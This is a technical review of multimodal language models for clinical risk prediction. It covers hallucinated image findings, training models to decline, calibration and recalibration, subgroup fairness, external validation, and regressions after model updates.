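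In risk prediction, the formula's average would be the correct risk for a patient without an X-ray if p̂ matched the hospital's own patients. Suppose 90% of patients have a normal X-ray and a 5% risk of death, and the other 10% have an abnormal one and a 55% risk. The average is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. But if the model answers as though it had the single most likely image, it gives everyone 5%, half the true risk. And if half of the X-rays in its training data were abnormal, averaging gives 30%, three times the true risk. So a model might fill in a missing scan harmlessly, but only if it averages over the possible images and p̂ matches the hospital's patients, and a hospital can't assume either.

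### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy, TIDE, has two stages. The first trains the projector to pick each question's own image from five candidates, a task on which a model that ignores images cannot beat chance. The second uses LoRA to fine-tune the language model on 3,000 questions, each paired in turn with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field, and a wrong image from a different field. The model is trained to decline to answer in the last three cases.

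They tested it on 1,000 held-out questions, also in four versions, with ten open models. On blank and wrong images, the original models produced mirages in 45 to 88% of cases. After training, the rate was 3 to 18% in all 15 training runs. Without further training, the improvement also carried over to MMStar, a general benchmark, where one model's rate fell from 38% to 5%.

An automated judge decided what counted as a mirage. Compared with human labels, it overestimated the rate both before and after, but the model versions ranked in the same order under both.

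The trained models also decline more valid images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 2.6% of valid images before training and between 3.5% and 25% after it, across four training runs that differed only in their random seed. Another model, InternVL3-8B, declined 44% after its one run. Runs with fewer mirages tended to decline more, so part of the variation comes from differences in the threshold for declining, which the team could shift afterwards. A hospital using such a model would have to measure how often it declines valid images, rather than rely on the published average.

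Wrong images from the same field, such as a chest X-ray from another patient, remained the hardest case. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate dropped from 74% to 0.4% on blank images but only from 38% to 24% on these wrong images.

The ablations are the most useful part for anyone fine-tuning a model on patient outcomes. They apply only the second stage to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first three numeric columns give the percentage of mirages for each kind of input.

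| Examples in the training data | Blank image | Wrong image, same field | Wrong image, other field | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Valid images only | 100 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0 |
| Valid and blank images | 0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0 |
| Valid images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| All four versions | 0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

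Ordinary fine-tuning, in which every image is correct, made mirages almost universal. UniPACT was trained in much the same way, so it would probably never flag a missing tracing. Training with blank images prevents mirages only when the image is blank, and teaching the model to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images hardly helps.

The table also suggests that the paper's second result matters more than its first. TIDE's first stage was meant to stop the model from ignoring images, but on its own it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mirage rate from 45% to 73%. The team trained a different contrast from the one in their proof. When they tried the proof's version as a check, the mirage rate stayed near its original level.

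Gurram and colleagues tried a similar remedy for models that report erased lesions. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on original, erased and control-edited images. The resulting model, MedScope-4B, reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and identified 84.9% of the real ones. On new collections, its rate of false reports stayed low (8.3%), but it found the lesion in only 47.6% of images, compared with 74.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

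The trained model also did no better than the untrained one on 103 pairs of unedited frames, each pair from the same patient's colonoscopy, with a polyp in one frame and not the other. Much of what it had learned about edited images apparently did not transfer to natural ones. After seeing this result, the team trained a second version on unedited frames, and it did much better on colonoscopy pairs from another hospital.

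### Detecting a mirage before anyone reads it

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and try to detect its mirages. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate, frozen image encoder to compare the question with the image, and withholds the answer if they do not match. Across 14 models, this reduced the mirage rate from 57–75% to 7.5%, and combining it with other checks reduced the rate to about 6 to 7%. Ahmed and colleagues found that a good detector of this kind rivalled TIDE on mirages for one model, but training kept more correct answers because a detector can only withhold them.

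A detector outside the model can check whether the image fits the question, but not whether the model used the image. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for signs of image use in the activations of two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B. They counted a response to a real image as mirage-like if the model gave nearly the same response without the image, and as grounded if the model responded without the image that it could not answer. To keep the probes from just learning the topic of the question, they reworded each question four times and looked for pairs in which one wording led to a mirage and another did not.

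Linear probes on one layer's activations separated the two classes with up to 75% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier that used only the words of the responses reached 45 to 67% on these pairs. Probes on the difference between the activations with and without the image reached 97% for Ovis and 96% for Qwen on VQA-RAD.

That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the labels come from comparing the responses with and without the image. A probe that receives the difference between the two runs already has much of the information that defines the labels. Using it also requires running the model twice, and one could then compare the two answers directly. The labels are also rough. If the X-ray shows fluid around the lung and the model would have guessed fluid without the image, the response counts as mirage-like even if the model did use the X-ray.

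Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from the text alone. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and answers from that. They base this on differences between benchmarks. The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the question text gives little help. They call the idea a hypothesis and have not tested it by intervening on the activations. If it is right, removing the questions that text alone can answer would reduce only the first kind.

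In practice, images are more often poor than missing. Hao and Floresca (2026), in *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, added noise or blur to images in 14 steps, the last of which was solid black, and let models answer that they didn't know. Only MedGemma gave enough confident, correct answers on clean images to be worth following through the steps. At the first step where its share of confident, correct answers had dropped to what always giving the same answer would score, it still committed to an answer in 16 to 100% of cases, depending on the kind of image and damage.

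Probes on MedGemma's activations predicted whether it would answer or abstain at that step, with AUROCs of 0.895 to 0.994. Because the probes predict the model's own choice, they would also confidently predict an answer when the model wrongly decides to give one. Hao and Floresca also count a correct answer at this step as a mirage, although a blurred image may still hold enough information to answer correctly for some patients.

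Models still have difficulty checking whether an image is suitable. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models could verify basics such as the type of scan, the body part and the orientation. Several models reported anomalies in normal inputs.

### When relying on the record is right

Nearly all of these experiments use questions about what an image shows. The answer has to come from the image, so an answer that stays the same without it suggests that the model is not using the image. This reasoning does not apply to prognosis, where the patient's record is often the stronger predictor. PRISM, for example, lost little accuracy without the current heart tracing. A model that estimates a 12% risk of death with an X-ray and 11.5% without it may be working correctly, and one that changed its estimate dramatically for each new X-ray would be worse.

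For prognosis, the size of the change matters more than whether there is one. A developer could replace each patient's X-ray with one from another patient with a similar record and measure how much AUROC and calibration worsen. If a fusion model gains two points from the X-ray and the language model gains none, the language model is failing to use information in the X-ray. If neither gains anything, the language model doesn't need fixing. Training a model to decline whenever an image is missing would make it withhold risk estimates from many patients for whom the record alone would have been enough.

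But this defence covers only models that give a sound estimate from the record and make clear that this is its source. A model can also fail in the opposite direction, as UniPACT seems to have done without its tracing. Silently filling in a missing scan is wrong even when the estimate is good, because a doctor who believes that a 5% risk estimate is partly based on the scan may cancel a repeat scan or send the patient home. An invented sentence about clear lungs accompanying the estimate could also end up in the patient's file as a finding.

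Calculating the risk from only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" can hide a missing input. Suppose the image is missing and the model assigns 97% probability to starting a sentence like "There is no image attached", 1% to "Yes" and 2% to "No". The calculation ignores the 97% and gives a risk of 1/3. A program could catch this by raising an alarm whenever the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" is low, but a model fine-tuned only on "Yes" and "No" answers may give them a high combined probability even when the image is missing.

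Some of the protection therefore has to come from ordinary software. Before any model receives a file, a program can check that the file has arrived, that it isn't blank, and that its patient number and date match the request. Vohra notes that an image can go missing when retrieval fails, when records are linked without their scans, or when an AI agent passes on only a description of the patient. Such checks would catch most of these cases at almost no cost. They would not catch a film labelled with the wrong patient's name, or a model that receives the right X-ray but doesn't use it.

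## Validation studies: calibration, patient groups and other hospitals

A model can use the right X-ray and rank patients well by risk but still give the wrong risk percentages. Doctors act on these percentages, for instance by moving everyone above 20% to a monitored bed, so validation studies compare predicted risks with what happened to the patients. More thorough studies repeat the comparison for separate patient groups and at hospitals that supplied no training data.

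### Output scores and stated percentages

A user can get a risk estimate from a language model by using the scores it gives "Yes" and "No" or by asking it to state a percentage. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model may be well calibrated on one and badly on the other. The stated percentage matters more in practice because doctors and other software usually see only the model's text.

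The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into groups by predicted risk, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A perfect score is 0.

In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of risk for three diagnoses in 660 hospital patients. They gave the patients' vital signs and laboratory values as text to two older models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. The table gives the ECEs for Llama 3 and XGBoost.

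| Method | Sepsis (43% of patients) | Arrhythmia (16%) | Heart failure (11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on the values | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3, output scores | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3, stated percentages | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| XGBoost on Llama 3's embeddings | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The 0.07 for sepsis is low by coincidence. The output scores for all patients lay between 0.323 and 0.337, and sepsis was common enough that a constant prediction of about a third was close to the actual rate. For heart failure, the same constant was about 0.22 too high. Both prompting methods ranked patients at chance level, with average AUROCs of 0.499 for output scores and 0.509 for stated percentages.

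The stated percentages were also unstable. When the team added the patient's sex to the description, Llama 3's error for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01. A plausible explanation is that the model's output changed from about 88% for nearly everyone to about 10%, which happens to be the true frequency.

Newer models rank patients much better, but their predicted risks can still be far off. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to estimate the risk of death for 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom died in hospital. Without examples, its AUROC was 0.874, compared with 0.913 for an XGBoost model trained on similar patients.

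The team did no formal calibration analysis, but their results allow a rough check. If a model is calibrated, at least half of the patients it gives a 50% or higher risk of death should die. GPT-5.3 gave 237 patients a risk that high, and 83 (35%) died. When the prompt included examples, all of them patients who had died, it gave 301 patients a risk that high, and 85 (28%) died. XGBoost gave 67 patients a risk that high, and 50 (75%) died.

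The best cut-offs also suggest that GPT-5.3 was poorly calibrated. Kuo and colleagues looked for the threshold that maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of deaths flagged) and specificity (the share of survivors not flagged). For a perfectly calibrated model, that threshold equals the overall death rate, which was 0.20 here. It was 0.16 for XGBoost and between 0.74 and 0.88 for GPT-5.3, depending on the prompt. The researchers submitted all 435 patients in one request, so the prediction for one patient may have depended on the others in the list.

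*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* reports better results. It compares a language model with intensive care specialists at predicting a shortage of blood to the brain after a burst aneurysm. The best cut-offs were 32 to 35%, and the reported accuracy figures imply that about 30% of patients had the complication, so the predicted risks were roughly right on average. But they were not very informative. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), was 0.183 to 0.189, only slightly better than the 0.21 from giving every patient a 30% risk.

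Training on outcomes can directly correct the probabilities a model states. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim of the company Lightning Rod Labs took 702 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III and cut each record at a random time. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote questions about what would happen next, such as whether the patient would need dialysis, and then answered them from the later notes. The team used 6,400 of these questions to train OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with LoRA. The model stated a probability p, and its reward was ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not. This reward is the negative of the usual training loss, and on average it is highest when p equals the event's true probability.

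| Model, on 500 new questions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 0.127 | 0.199 | 0.699 |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained | 0.040 | 0.145 | 0.799 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.042 | 0.146 | 0.795 |
| Same probability for every question | – | 0.200 | – |

The untrained model ranked the questions moderately well, but its poor calibration cancelled that benefit, so its Brier score was no better than a constant guess would get. The trained model's lead over GPT-5 is negligible. Among the 50 questions with the highest predicted risks, the event happened in 42 for the trained model and 41 for GPT-5. With 500 questions in ten equal groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.04 by chance. GPT-5 nearly matched the trained model without training on the task, so a prompted model need not be poorly calibrated. Calibration has to be measured for each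 model, prompt and outcome.

### Test sets and training sets with too many sick patients

An ECE depends on how common the condition is in the test set. In Kale and Bajwa's study of collapsed lungs, Qwen2.5-VL was 97.6% confident on average and right 50% of the time, for an ECE of 0.476. MedGemma was 99.2% confident on average and right 66.3% of the time, for an ECE of 0.329. Lingshu's ECE was only 0.074.

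But half of the X-rays in this test showed a collapsed lung, and Qwen always answered "No". In a population where 2.4% of X-rays show one, the same answers with the same confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated, but Qwen would still miss every collapsed lung. Calibration measured on an artificially balanced test set therefore doesn't show how well calibrated a model would be on a ward.

The same problem arises when developers train on equal numbers of patients with and without a rare outcome. Suppose only 5% of real patients have the outcome, and the model gives a patient a risk of 0.30. In the training data, 100 patients like this one would include 30 with the outcome and 70 without. On the ward there are 19 patients without the outcome for each one with it, so each of the 70 has to count 19 times:

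$$\frac{30}{30 + 70 \times 19} = \frac{30}{1360} \approx 0.022$$

The patient's real risk is about 2%. In general, one converts the risk to odds, p / (1 − p), and divides by 19:

| Raw risk from balanced training | Real risk if 5% have the outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.006 |
| 0.30 | 0.022 |
| 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 0.80 | 0.174 |
| 0.95 | 0.500 |

This miscalibration does not affect AUROC because the order of the patients stays the same. To monitor everyone with a real risk above 20%, a hospital would have to set the threshold on the raw score at 0.83. A threshold of 0.20 would flag patients with a real risk as low as 1.3%.

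*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) gives an example from a model that predicts death in intensive care but is not a language model. Its developers trained it on balanced classes. On eICU-CRD, a collection of records from other American hospitals, its Brier score was 0.174, worse than the 0.105 that would result from giving every patient the average death rate.

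### Recalibration

The correction for balanced training assumes that the model is right about everything except the overall frequency. A more general method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to patients whose outcomes are known:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here p is the raw risk and p′ the corrected one. Changing a moves all the risks up or down. The balanced-sample correction is the special case b = 1 and a = ln(1/19) = −2.94. If b is below 1, the correction pulls extreme risks towards the middle, which helps when the model's raw risks are too close to 0 or 1.

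Platt scaling fitted on MIMIC-IV patients reduced the event-graph model's Brier score on eICU-CRD from 0.174 to 0.088. This is better than the 0.097 of APACHE IVa, an established intensive care score.

*Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026), an audit of models that combine several data types to predict cancer survival, had similar results. The models ranked patients well but gave unreliable survival probabilities, which Platt scaling largely corrected at the time point studied. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that replaces the straight line in the formula with a staircase of any rising shape, didn't help. Its corrected probabilities were still unreliable in four of five test rounds, probably because the staircase had fitted random variation in a small sample.

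Platt scaling requires numerical risks and some local outcomes but not the model's weights, so a hospital could apply it to the percentages a commercial model gives in its text answers. The hospital would have to keep the model version and prompt constant, because a different prompt moved GPT-5.3's best cut-off from 0.74 to 0.88. Recalibration cannot make Llama 3's output scores useful in the study of 660 patients, because the scores were nearly the same for everyone.

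### Deferring the uncertain cases

A developer can also try to identify the predictions that a doctor should check. In *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout (2026) did this for predictions of death in hospital made from the first 48 hours of intensive care measurements and a chest X-ray. Their system, MedCertAIn, is a fusion model without a language model. It learns a range for each weight instead of a single value, draws weights from these ranges several times and averages the resulting risks.

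They also trained the model on examples where it should be unsure. They corrupted all 4,485 training examples, for instance by blurring the X-ray or reversing the order of the measurements, and added 862 real patients whose X-ray and record seemed to match poorly. Training pushed the predictions for these examples towards maximum uncertainty, which is a probability of 50% for a yes-or-no outcome.

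To score the result, the team removed the most uncertain patients in steps, from 0% to 99% of all patients, and averaged the AUROC over the steps. This "selective AUROC" was 0.857 for MedCertAIn and 0.659 for the same fusion model without the new training. The ordinary AUROCs were much closer, at 0.835 and 0.819. Most of the gain came from the corrupted examples. Training with these alone gave a selective AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.749 for the mismatched pairs alone.

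It is strange that the plain model got worse when it could skip hard cases (0.659 against 0.819). The reason is probably the measure of uncertainty, which was the entropy of the predicted risk:

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This uncertainty score depends only on the predicted risk p and is largest at 0.5. If a model rarely predicts a risk above 50%, the patients with the highest uncertainty scores are those with the highest risk, and removing them leaves a low-risk group that is hard to rank. Deferring the highest-risk patients to a doctor is a reasonable policy, but a hospital could do it without estimating uncertainty. The score is also the same for a patient whose 10% risk is well established and one whose 10% is a guess.

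MedCertAIn pushes the predicted risk of death for unusual patients towards 50%, which makes the prediction less accurate if far fewer than half of such patients die. Lechuga López and colleagues acknowledge that better selective scores did not always come with better calibration. Developers may do better to report the risk and the uncertainty as two separate numbers.

### Differences between patient groups

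A model can be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for every patient group. If it predicts a 10% risk for all patients, but 13% of the men and 7% of the women have the outcome, its prediction still matches the overall rate when there are equal numbers of men and women. Researchers therefore have to check calibration in each group separately, but most studies of medical images measure missed findings rather than the accuracy of predicted risks.

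Older patients have more disease on their X-rays, so a raw difference between age groups may only reflect the mix of cases. To make the comparison fair, Kale and Bajwa drew 72 X-rays for every combination of two sexes, three age bands, seven findings and the presence or absence of the finding, for a total of 6,048. After correcting for the 16 comparisons, they found no difference by sex or age.

This null result doesn't rule out sizeable differences between men and women on single findings. The team calculated that its statistical test could reliably detect differences of about 5 percentage points, which fits a comparison of the 1,512 X-rays per sex that show any finding. Each single finding has only 216 X-rays per sex, and by the same calculation the test could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. It could easily have failed to detect an 8-point gap between men and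 women in missed lung collapses.

A model can also appear fair because it performs poorly. Qwen2.5-VL detected no collapsed lungs in either sex, so it treated men and women identically. In risk prediction, *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (2025) rated GPT-4 the fairest of the models it compared, but found that this fairness came with poor performance. A fairness figure has to be read alongside the accuracy in each group.

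In predicting death, MedCertAIn had an AUROC of 0.827 for women and 0.810 for men, and between 0.811 and 0.832 across three age bands. Its selective AUROC varied much more by age, at 0.863 for patients over 60 and 0.723 for those aged 18 to 45, so deferral worked considerably worse for younger patients. The published uncertainties reflect only repeated training runs, not the limited number of patients, which is 1,242 for the whole test set.

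There is much less evidence on ethnicity. The X-ray collection that Kale and Bajwa used records age and sex but not ethnicity. They cite a 2021 audit of older chest X-ray classifiers that reported underdiagnosis in under-served populations, but current models may not behave the same way. When Vohra withheld the image, the invented diagnoses varied with the patient's stated race, so text about a patient can shift an answer even without a scan. HeLM's developers used only data from people of European ancestry, so its accuracy for anyone else is unknown.

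Predictions may be less accurate for groups whose records contain less information. *Will large language models transform clinical prediction?* (Yildiz, Nenadic and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers often include only patients with a minimum number of visits. People from deprived areas and some ethnic minorities may see doctors less often, so they are more likely to be excluded from the training data. Those who remain have shorter records, which can make them look healthier than they are.

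### Patients who leave before the outcome

Yildiz and colleagues also criticise how these models handle time. Most studies predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as death within a year, but some patients move away or change hospital before the year is over, so their outcomes are unknown, or "censored".

Suppose 1,000 patients leave hospital and 10% of those still alive die in each half-year. The true one-year risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. In the first half-year 100 die, and then 300 of the remaining 900 move away. Of the 600 who stay, 60 die in the second half-year, so the hospital records 160 deaths. Counting the 300 as survivors gives a risk of 16%, and dropping them gives 160/700, or 23%. A model that fits either set of labels well will predict the wrong risk.

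Survival methods avoid this by using each patient only for as long as the record lasts. They estimate the risk h in each period among those who are still under observation, and combine the periods:

$$P(\text{alive after } T \text{ periods}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

With h = 100/1,000 in the first half-year and 60/600 in the second, the result is 0.81, which is correct. This method works only if the patients who leave are no sicker or healthier than those who stay. Zhang and colleagues trained their fusion model for lung clots with a loss that accounts for censoring, and Yildiz and colleagues recommend combining language models with survival methods of this kind. One could also ask a language model about one period at a time.

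Competing events are a related problem, because a patient who dies cannot be readmitted. A low predicted risk of readmission may be correct for someone who is about to die, and a doctor could easily misread it as good news.

This 2025 commentary reports no new experiments. It describes calibration as a critical gap and external validation as limited. Several of the 2026 studies above measure calibration, but hardly any of them test a multimodal language model on patient outcomes.

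### Other hospitals and later years

External validation means testing a model on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. Zhang and colleagues' best model for predicting death after a lung clot had an AUROC 0.12 lower on 435 scans from Stanford's INSPECT collection than on data from their own institution. For models that used only the scan or only the record, the AUROC fell by about 0.13. The team suggests that differences in scanning protocols, patients and the completeness of records explain the drops, but did not test which of them mattered.

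The death rates also differed, with 7% of patients in the first group and 19% in the second dying within a year of the scan. A model that had learned the first rate would probably greatly underestimate risk at Stanford, unless its inputs reflected why those patients were sicker.

The event-graph study has the most detailed calibration figures. It recalibrated the model on MIMIC-IV and measured the calibration slope, the b that a new Platt scaling would need (ideally 1). The slope was 0.90 to 0.98 on three test sets from MIMIC-IV but 0.72 on eICU-CRD, so at other hospitals high predicted risks were too high and low ones too low. Comparing averages alone would have missed this, because the average predicted risk was almost right. Gradient-boosted trees had a better slope (0.84) but overestimated the risk on average.

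Differences in equipment and how it is used are one reason for such losses. A portable X-ray taken from the front of a patient lying in bed makes the heart look larger than a standard film taken from behind does. In an extreme case, PRISM's developers had heart tracings from Stanford with one lead instead of 12.

Coding habits also differ between hospitals and over time. American hospitals replaced the ICD-9 diagnosis codes with ICD-10 in October 2015, in the middle of the period that MIMIC-IV covers, so the same disease has different codes in different years. Writing codes out as words helps with this, but not if one hospital codes every minor diagnosis for billing and another codes only the main one.

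Medicine also changes over time. A new treatment can halve the death rate from a disease without changing the model's inputs, and Yildiz and colleagues list this kind of drift among the unsolved problems. Temporal validation, which trains on earlier patients and tests on later ones, can detect it, but a random split of old records cannot. The transplant study that tested on the latest 20% of its records used temporal validation.

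When a language model is tested on another hospital's data, that data must also be absent from its pretraining data. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026) therefore used three clinical datasets published after the cut-off dates of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. With fewer than 50 training patients, the two models still did better on average than conventional methods, so their advantage on small samples doesn't come from having memorised the data.

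Training on local data recovers much of the performance a model loses when it moves to a new hospital. PRISM improved markedly at Stanford after fine-tuning there, and Yildiz and colleagues describe the same pattern for MOTOR, a model for time-to-event prediction. Recalibration alone takes fewer patients, but enough of them must have the outcome. The suggested minimum for a full check is 200 events, so a hospital where 5% of patients have the outcome needs records from 4,000 patients.

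### The order for a scan is information

Doctors decide who gets a scan, and a model can use that decision to predict outcomes without using the image itself. Suppose that at hospital A, doctors order a chest X-ray for the 30% of patients who worry them, and 12% of these patients die, compared with 2% of the other patients. Among 1,000 patients, 36 of the 50 who die have an X-ray, as do 264 of the 950 who survive. A model that uses only whether a patient had an X-ray would have an AUROC of 0.72 for predicting death.

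Suppose that hospital B has similar patients but X-rays everyone on arrival. The same model gives every patient a risk of 12%, more than twice the true average, and its AUROC is 0.5, even though nothing is wrong with the images or the X-ray machine. A team that compared the model with and without X-rays at hospital A might have wrongly credited the gain to the content of the images.

Many tests of missing data don't examine why the data are missing. Hooman, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, built a fusion model with ten separate paths for measurements, notes, X-rays and their combinations. To simulate a missing X-ray, they switched off every path that uses it and gave more weight to the rest. But they did this with patients who had all three kinds of data, so doctors had ordered an X-ray for all of them. The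 test therefore covers a failed upload, but not patients who never needed an X-ray and are probably healthier.

MedCertAIn has the same limitation. Its developers used 6,215 stays that had both kinds of data and lasted at least 48 hours, about a tenth of the intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV, so its predicted risks may not be accurate for the rest. A model that accepts patients with and without scans can learn how the two groups differ, but what it learns applies only where doctors order scans in the same way. A hospital can easily check this by comparing predicted with observed risks separately for patients with and without scans, and by repeating the comparison whenever its rules for ordering scans change.

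## Experiments on sharing one model across clinical tasks

A hospital could use a single text backbone to predict death and readmission, describe X-rays and answer doctors' questions. Developers hope that sharing the backbone will improve performance on each task and leave them with only one system to maintain. But validation is harder when one model performs several tasks, and a fault in the backbone can affect all of them.

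### What sharing gains

Joint training seems to help when the tasks are closely related. *Beyond Discrete Tokens* (2026) describes a model that can make any of four measurements from heart ultrasounds, depending on the prompt. After training on all four, its average error for the thickness of the wall between the ventricles was 1.36 mm, compared with 1.44 mm for a model trained on that measurement alone. For the back wall of the left ventricle, the error fell from 1.27 to 1.16 mm. All four measurements depend on finding edges in the same kind of picture, so this is close to a best case for joint training.

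Sharing a model helps less when the tasks have less in common. *Multitask Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Images* (2025) trained one image network on both 2D images and 3D scans. Tasks as different as reading pathology slides and CT volumes gained little from each other but did not get worse. *fMRI-LM* (2025), a language model that accepts scans of brain activity, improved modestly on two clinical datasets with joint training, but separately trained models did better on two cognitive tests in older adults.

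Belyaeva and colleagues suspected that HeLM beat logistic regression on three conditions because it had learned from seven at once. To check, they trained a separate HeLM for each of the three, and the shared model performed about the same as the separate ones. Its AUROC for heart attack was 0.73, against 0.72 for the separate model, and both had an AUPRC of 0.69 for high blood pressure. UniPACT did gain from sharing one model across tasks, but mostly on one group of two outcomes.

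The engineering argument for sharing one model is stronger, because MDS-ED has 1,443 outcomes and no hospital could maintain a separate predictor for each. But a fusion model can also be shared across tasks, and the one built for MDS-ED predicts all 1,428 diagnoses with a single network. The language model's advantage over a fusion model is that a new task needs a new question instead of a new output, and the model can also converse, at least in principle.

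### When one task damages another

In these experiments, the models learned all their tasks at the same time. A hospital is more likely to add tasks over the years, and a model trained only on the newest task can lose its ability to do the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Shaaban, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Continual Learning for Heterogeneous Medical Visual Question Answering*, measured it in MedGemma-4B. They fine-tuned the model on five tasks with images from 19 public datasets, either all together or one after another, and updated the same LoRA matrices throughout. Their forgetting ratio is

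$$\text{FR} = \frac{\text{best score during training} - \text{final score}}{\text{best score during training}}$$

so 0 means that the model kept everything and 1 that it lost everything. For cell counting, which they scored by the size of the error, the ratio is the relative increase in error.

They also tried five remedies. The most consistent was elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the training loss:

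$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here θ_i is a weight, θ_i* is its value after the previous task, and F_i estimates how much that task depended on the weight. Training can still change unimportant weights freely, but changing important ones adds a large penalty to the loss.

| Task, in training order | All together | One after another | FR | One after another, with penalty | FR |
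|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (balanced accuracy) | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Several labels per image (F1) | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Detection (F1) | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Cell counting (average error) | 261 | 372 | 0.34 | 318 | 0.00 |
| Report writing (GREEN score) | 0.72 | 0.72 | – | 0.72 | – |

The scores for sequential training are averages over the stages, so the 0.16 for classification includes the high score from just after the model learned that task. With a forgetting ratio of 0.94, the final balanced accuracy can't have been above 0.06. Random guessing would usually do better, which suggests the model had stopped answering in the expected format. Shaaban and colleagues found that after learning to write reports, most versions gave long answers even to questions that needed short ones. The model may therefore have kept some of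 its medical knowledge. The experiment did not test risk prediction, where software can compare the scores of "Yes" and "No" without relying on the format of the answer.

The order of the tasks also mattered. One remedy gave each task its own LoRA matrices but summed them all when the model answered. Its report-writing score was 0.71 when report writing was the last task and 0.26 to 0.30 when it came earlier.

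A better design switches on only the matrices that the current task needs. *Two-Stage Mixture-of-LoRA for Multi-Task Medical Vision-Language Learning* (2026) trains MedGemma 1.5 on six tasks with one shared set of LoRA matrices and one set per task. It then freezes the shared set and refines each task's set separately, so refining one task cannot damage another. The paper adds this second stage because the model learns tasks at different speeds, and training until it has learned the slowest may harm its performance on those it learned earlier. The same problem applies to joint training. The design requires the current task to be specified, which hospital software can do when it requests a prediction such as readmission risk.

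When the task is unknown, a small network called a router can choose which set of LoRA matrices to use. In *Sparse Spectral LoRA*, Nejati Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on one medical dataset and then on questions about pathology images. A model with ordinary LoRA lost over 50% of its accuracy on the first dataset, and one with several sets of matrices and a router lost over 20%. Their own version, MedQwen, which starts each set from a different part of the pretrained weights, lost about 5%. These results cover only one pair of datasets, whereas a hospital might add ten tasks.

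After tuning for asthma risk, HeLM added a yes or no to its answers, which is a milder case of the same problem. Belyaeva and colleagues expected more varied training examples to help. In the meantime, they got sensible exercise advice by having HeLM calculate the risk and passing the percentage as text to another language model, PaLM 2, though this requires two models instead of one.

Tasks can interfere with each other even without any training. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) reports that a multimodal model can do worse on a task when a different kind of task comes earlier in the same conversation. A hospital can easily avoid this by starting a new conversation for each risk estimate.

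### Updates that make some answers worse

Developers replace their models often, and the new version usually has a better average score. Some patients can still get a worse answer. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call it a negative flip when the old model was right and the new one is wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one gets wrong:

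$$\text{NFR} = P(\text{new model wrong} \mid \text{old model right})$$

One example is the question of which animal is the loudest on Earth. Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. On a set of 164 programming problems, the old models solved 43 to 125, depending on the pair of versions, and the new models failed 10 to 17 of the problems the old ones had solved.

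*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured the same thing for models that judge search results. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the correct judgements with one prompt, and a second prompt gave much higher losses for nearly all model families. Suppose a hospital updated its model with the same 6.7% loss, and the number of correct answers rose from about 800 to about 830 per 1,000 patients. The net gain of 30 would consist of 84 new correct answers and 54 new mistakes. Going back to the old model doesn't solve the problem either, since returning from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3 lost 21.8% of the newer model's correct judgements.

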